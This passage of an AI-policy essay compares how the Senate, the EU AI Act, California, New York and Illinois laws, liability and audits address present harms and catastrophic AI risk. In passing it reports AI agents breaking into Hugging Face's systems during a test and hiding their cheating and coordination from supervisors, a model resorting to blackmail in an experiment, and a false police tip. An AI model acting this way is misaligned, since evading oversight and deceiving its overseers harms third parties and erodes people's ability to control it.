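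The elections are strong evidence against the idea that the AI industry has a single plan to frighten governments into regulating it, because some of its richest members paid to defeat a legislator who had regulated it. The elections don't rule out such a plan at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, helped to fund the other side. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's network and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that none of it be spent on elections. That condition has limited effect if the gift frees other money for campaigning.

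### When a motive counts as evidence

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. A company that sells smoke alarms benefits from warning about fires, but the danger of fire is real. Whether AI could escape human control depends on the systems and the people in charge of them, not on who gains from saying so.

A speaker's motive matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real. A company that benefits from warnings might issue one 90 percent of the time if the danger is real and 60 percent of the time if it is not. Its warning should raise the legislator's estimate only to about 14 percent. A scientist with nothing to gain might speak up 60 percent of the time if the danger is real and 10 percent if it is not. That warning should raise the estimate to 40 percent. Warnings from ten such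 scientists should count for less than ten independent warnings, because the scientists may all have been persuaded by the same few papers.

Amodei's estimate of when AI will become dangerous should therefore carry less weight, as should the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's published assessment, because outsiders cannot check either. Conservatives in the Engagious focus groups seem to have discounted executives' warnings in this way. Bengio's comparison between AI goals and contracts should be discounted much less, because readers can judge it without trusting him, and so should the Hugging Face break-in, because the victim confirmed it. Admissions that embarrass a company, such as Anthropic's report that Claude had sent police a false tip, are also more believable than boasts.

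The same test applies to people who say there is nothing to fear. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies that regulation might slow down. Nick Clegg dismissed speculative predictions about AI while he was a senior executive at Meta, which was building AI. Their reassurances also deserve less weight, but arguments such as Andrew Ng's calculation should be judged on whether their steps are sound.

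A company's self-interest matters most when it helps to write a law, because a small change in a threshold can exempt its own products or cover a rival's. Anthropic's support for SB 53 gives legislators good reason to ask a start-up and a civil rights group about the details before they accept Anthropic's advice on them, though it is no reason to doubt that an AI system could escape.

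## How have distant risks and present-day legal questions been handled together in law?

A legislature concerned about both biased hiring software and runaway AI has to decide whether to discuss them together, cover them in the same statute and use the same legal tools. The US Senate held a separate meeting on each subject in 2023. The European Union wrote one law with separate tiers of duties, while California, New York and Illinois passed statutes that deal only with catastrophe. Some tools, such as liability and incident reports, can address both present-day harms and catastrophic risks.

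### Separate meetings in the Senate

Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer and three other senators hosted nine closed forums on AI for more than 150 experts. The sixth, on 8 November, covered privacy and liability, and the eighth, on 6 December, covered "doomsday scenarios".

According to Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023), senators discussing liability asked whether AI companies should pay only when they are careless or whenever their products cause harm. They also asked how to divide responsibility when one firm supplies the training data, another builds the model and a third sells the application. Most participants thought responsibility should fall on whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. A month later, Schumer opened the doomsday forum by giving each person 30 seconds to state their probabilities of doom and of hope from general AI.

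Despite the division, participants discussed present and long-term risks together. In November, Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation complained that people had used fear of future risks to attack open-source AI. In December, several participants argued that dealing with present problems would help prevent long-term ones. Okezue Bell, president of the group Fidutam, gave discrimination and disinformation as examples of problems that might "snowball".

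The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a policy roadmap in May 2024. They mentioned "doomsday scenarios" only in the introduction and gave the relevant section the milder title "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

| Subject | What the senators recommended |
|---|---|
| Privacy | A strong, comprehensive federal law covering data security, consent, consumers' rights and data brokers |
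| Liability | Committees should consider whether developers, deployers and users need new or clearer standards |
| "AI risks" | Companies should test their systems and hold back any that fail industry standards; committees should consider rules based on what a system can do, and work out when to require tests before release |
| General AI (under "National Security") | Committees should define it, estimate how likely and how dangerous it is, and then develop a policy |

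Privacy was the only issue on which the senators clearly called for a law. Liability is as much a present-day question as privacy, but they asked committees to consider it, much as they did with catastrophic risk. They seem to have been firm where the experts already agreed, whether the harm was present or distant.

Separate meetings gave each subject time and suitable experts. Sixteen people discussed privacy and liability without competing with extinction for attention, which should reassure anyone who accepts the distraction hypothesis. But questions that belonged to both meetings were missed. The roadmap's passage on developers' liability is about harm to consumers, and most victims of an engineered pathogen would not be customers of the company whose model helped make it. Similarly, Hugging Face was not acting as OpenAI's customer when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The senators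 also did not ask in the roadmap whether the threat of lawsuits could make a catastrophe less likely.

The Congress that held the forums ended in January 2025 without passing a comprehensive privacy law or binding rules on catastrophic AI risk.

### Two tiers in one European law

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI mainly by what people use it for. Sorting by use works badly for a model that can be used for almost anything, as Senator Hirono pointed out at the 2023 Senate hearing. After ChatGPT's release, European negotiators added duties for general-purpose models, and the Act became law in 2024.

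One tier covers high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and border control. Companies that supply these systems must manage risks, check data quality, keep records and make sure people can oversee the systems. Another tier covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

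Suppose a software company uses a leading chatbot model to build a tool that decides who gets a loan. The software company must address the risk that the tool discriminates. The model's developer must address the risk that the model helps someone make a weapon, and must also give the software company the information it needs to meet its duties. A regulator can therefore trace a problem with a loan decision back to the model, which is the best argument for putting both sets of duties in one statute.

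The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples in its preamble include chemical weapons, models that copy themselves and harmful bias. A code of practice published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show compliance, lists four risks that they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Bias is not on that list, so someone who worries mainly about discrimination has to rely mostly on the Act's high-risk tier.

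Lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and moved the duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, have applied since August 2025, so the EU's rules on loss of control will have applied for 28 months before its rules on biased hiring software do.

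The two outcomes had different causes, so this was not simply a victory for people who worry about catastrophe over people who worry about present harms. The high-risk tier covers many companies, which complained about the burden, and the technical standards they needed were late. The systemic-risk tier covers only a few large developers. The same amendment also banned AI apps that make fake nude images of real people, so lawmakers did not lose interest in present harms altogether.

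The delays do show how slow a comprehensive law can be. Six years and eight months will have passed between the Commission's draft and the first high-risk duties. That is longer than the six years of preparation in the earlier example, in which a government had two years of warning. A single statute also gives opponents of any part a reason to reopen the whole law.

### California's second attempt

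California's legislators chose a separate statute, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. It would have applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", install a way to shut the model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check who was buying enough of it to train such a model.

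Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill regulated models by size, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

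His complaint about risky settings resembles Andrew Ng's case for regulating applications and has the same weakness, because a model that can explain how to make a pathogen is dangerous even if its developer sells it for homework help.

He then convened the working group that wrote the California report on frontier AI, and he signed the successor bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Legislators kept the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, although he had criticised it. The biggest change was to replace the duty of reasonable care with a requirement that the largest developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law does not say how good the framework has to be.

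*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill, lists further concessions that industry won in the legislature. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also raised the annual revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million.

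New York's legislature also passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act than the one that will take effect. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul obtained amendments that cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, whose definition of catastrophic risk is virtually identical to those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

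| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with main duties from 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Over 10²⁶ calculations |
| Heaviest duties | All developers of covered models | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
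| Scale of catastrophe | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | As in California | As in California |
| Central duty | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Independent audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
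| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Most details of the three enacted laws come from a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three shorten the 15-day or 72-hour deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

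The laws differ most in their penalties. SB 1047 could have fined a developer that spent $1 billion on computing for a model $100 million for a first violation that hurt someone, and $300 million for a second. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. A large developer could easily afford to ignore the state laws, though it may obey them to protect its reputation.

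### How the case for the bills changed

In 2024, California's legislators justified SB 1047 by warning in the bill's findings that future AI development could help people create biological, chemical and nuclear weapons if it is not properly subject to human control. Governor Gavin Newsom responded by demanding evidence.

Supporters of SB 53 talked much more about trust and growth. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, argued that SB 53 would show that "safety does not stifle success". The Office of the Governor of California's signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), does not mention catastrophe, the law's central concept. It says the law will enhance "online safety" and build public trust, and lists California's AI companies and its share of AI jobs. Newsom also recommended the law to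 other states as a blueprint, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

Committee staff had given legislators a fuller analysis, which described the risk of losing control of AI, including the experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail, alongside present harms such as deepfakes, bias and lost privacy. A legislator worried about deepfakes could have read it as a reason to vote for SB 53, even though the bill addresses deepfakes only if they contribute to a catastrophe.

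By 2026, supporters of AI regulation could point to actual events. Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, said the harms were not theoretical, citing an AI-inspired mass shooting and the use of AI to attack a municipal water and drainage utility (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Mary Edly-Allen, its Senate sponsor, still spoke of acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, opposed it.

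Didech's examples are good reasons to worry about AI, but they do not fit his bill, SB 315, well. The bill uses California's definition of catastrophe, which would not cover a shooting by an ordinary gunman who had talked to a chatbot. The examples better support a law on chatbots' advice to violent people, which could apply to a single death.

Separate statutes are short, affect few companies and passed with support from both parties. Anthropic backed SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI backed SB 315. Separate statutes also leave legislators free to deal with present harms elsewhere. For example, critics of the 2023 pause letter called for companies to disclose their training data. SB 53 doesn't require this, but another California law has required a summary of the data since January 2026. The disadvantage of separate statutes is that their supporters gave up nearly every provision that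 could stop a dangerous release.

By their lawmakers' estimate, the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market, so their rules work almost as a national standard. Congress may replace these state rules. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026. The bill would require audits and incident reports under one national standard.

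### Would developers have had to report the Hugging Face break-in?

The escape of OpenAI's agents is a useful test of these laws because it is the kind of event their supporters feared. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident that a developer must report. Three require actual harm: death or injury caused by theft of a model or tampering with it, a catastrophe that has happened, and death or injury caused by loss of control. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and nothing suggests $1 billion of damage.

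The remaining kind involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Axios reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. This may qualify, but OpenAI could have argued that the test was designed to produce deception, which the law exempts, or that the deception did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law requires. The first argument looks weak because the agents were taking a cybersecurity test, which was meant to measure hacking. The second is a matter of judgement, which the company makes first.

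SB 1047 would have given OpenAI less room to argue. It covered any event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm because a model acted on its own rather than at a user's request, or because technical controls failed badly. Legislators narrowed SB 53 to answer industry's objections, and the narrower version excluded most near misses. Regulators trying to prevent a first catastrophe need to hear about near misses most, because they have no catastrophes to study.

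### An outright ban

The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced in September 2026 is far stricter. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules in place. MeriTalk reports that the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026).

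Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone has good reason to prefer Sanders and Casar's ban to SB 53, under which a company could build superintelligence and publish a framework about it. The ban's weakness is its definition, which also covers general AI, any system that someone could "easily" modify to match people, and any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Although a developer can count calculations before training starts, it cannot know in advance whether the finished model will match people at enough tasks, and a prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale do. Criminal law normally has to give people clearer notice of what it forbids.

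The ban would also do little for job applicants rejected by biased software, because such software can be quite simple. Sanders had tried to combine the two concerns six months earlier. His Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. Its conditions cover workers, privacy and civil rights as well as the future of humanity. That gives people with very different worries a reason to support it. But it would also delay data centres that have nothing to do with most of those worries, and any one unresolved issue could keep the moratorium in force.

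### Collecting damages before the disaster

Liability was the main legal question in the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. EU countries must apply an updated law on defective products from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless.

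Liability laws can in principle address both present-day harms and distant risks, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. They work less well as the harm grows. A company worth $100 billion that causes $10 trillion of damage can lose only about 1 percent of that amount, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the harm. If everyone were dead, no one could enforce liability.

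Tort law lets injured people claim compensation. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed that courts make developers pay punitive damages on top of compensation when a smaller accident reveals that they were also risking something far worse.

Suppose a company releases a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 335 million Americans. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $3.35 billion. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $100 million accident that leaves the courts working. After such an accident, a court would order the company to pay the $100 million plus $33.5 billion. The second amount is ten times the expected harm because the company has only a 1 in 10 chance of having to pay it. Before the release, the company would therefore face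 an expected cost equal to the full risk it was imposing on everyone else.

Weil also wants strict liability for developing unpredictable, highly capable systems, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. He wants companies to carry more insurance as the danger rises, so that there is money to pay claims and insurers have a reason to inspect developers' precautions.

This has advantages over a licence. Legislators would not have to decide in advance which models are dangerous, and the developer, who knows most about its own system, would have to think hardest about the risk. People injured by ordinary AI products would benefit from strict liability even if no catastrophe ever occurred.

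The punitive damages are harder to defend. A court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider such estimates too unreliable for policy. If a jury chose 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million, the extra payment would rise to $335 billion. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, and in this example they are 335 times as large. Most important, the scheme depends on smaller accidents coming first, so a developer whose system behaves well until it can no longer be stopped would have paid nothing by then.

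After the Hugging Face break-in, a traditional lawsuit would have focused on the victim's losses, which were probably small compared with OpenAI's revenue. Weil would have the court also consider how much worse the intrusion might have been. If the court could agree on an amount, OpenAI would then pay heavily for running the test without its usual safeguards.

State laws on catastrophic AI risk leave room for lawsuits under existing law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives victims no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce it, but it preserves every remedy they already have. If a company promised a safeguard in its published framework and then failed to use it, victims could also cite that in court as good evidence of carelessness.

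### Reports, audits and whistleblowers

Other tools can also serve both concerns, depending on how legislators write them. European developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, which include a single death, serious damage to property and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. They can therefore use the same form to report a teenager's suicide and a model's attempted escape. SB 53 and its successors exclude nearly all incidents like the suicide. Officials learn about more kinds of harm from a broad reporting duty, but a small agency that receives thousands of reports may miss the most important one.

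Audits for present-day harms transfer less easily to catastrophic risks. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have their automated hiring tools independently audited for bias every year. Comparing the success rates of men and women doesn't show whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Both kinds of audit need rules on independence, however, and Illinois has written good ones, which bar the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bar payment that depends on the result. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of qualified firms, because financial auditors rarely understand AI safety and safety researchers have rarely carried out formal audits.

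The Illinois audit is also narrow, since the auditor only has to judge whether a developer followed the law and its own framework. The trade association TechNet still complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could do everything it promised and still release something risky. He wants outside experts to judge whether a model is ready for release, which would bring back a version of what Newsom vetoed.

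Whistleblower protection could be the easiest legal tool to use for both distant and present-day harms, since an employee who sees a company hiding something needs the same protection whatever it is. But California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves handling the risk of critical safety incidents, and mainly when they report a danger of catastrophe or a breach of SB 53 itself. SB 1047 would have protected contractors too. An engineer who discovers that a model discriminates has to rely on California's general employment law, which protects people who report illegal conduct but may not protect those who report harmful conduct that is legal.

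### Agreeing on a law without agreeing on why

Academics had suggested this sort of cooperation before any of these bills existed. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued that people concerned with near-term and long-term AI should work together on selected policies while keeping their own views of what matters. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. For example, two judges can agree that the police searched a house illegally without settling the philosophical question, even if one cares about privacy and the other about property.

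SB 53, for example, had the support of labour unions, civil society groups and AI safety groups. Its sponsors were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The bill provided for incident reports and set up a body to plan a public computing cluster for research, with three seats for labour representatives. A union could support the bill because of the planning body, while a safety group supported it because of the incident reports.

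Seth Baum proposed a more ambitious reconciliation in 2018. He thought the important division was between researchers who develop AI out of intellectual curiosity and those who want it to benefit society, and he hoped that people worried about present AI and people worried about future AI would work together as part of the second group. This division fits university departments better than companies competing for customers, whose main motive is neither curiosity nor social benefit.

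Stix and Maas ask for less, so their proposal is more realistic, but it helps only with policies that both groups already have some reason to want. The White House's "same policies" argument of 2016 relied on a similar overlap. A ban on superintelligence, or a shutdown switch for every large model, makes little sense to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, however tactfully advocates handle the reasons for it. If advocates of such measures support only what everyone can accept, they may get a series of modest laws and run out of time for the ones they think would work.

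Unspoken disagreements also return when officials have to apply the law. People who want audits because of discrimination and people who want them because of bioweapons can vote for the same bill, as long as it specifies little about what auditors must examine. But an auditor with one month and five specialists inside a company cannot investigate both subjects thoroughly, so the two groups will have to argue about priorities when someone writes the auditor's instructions.
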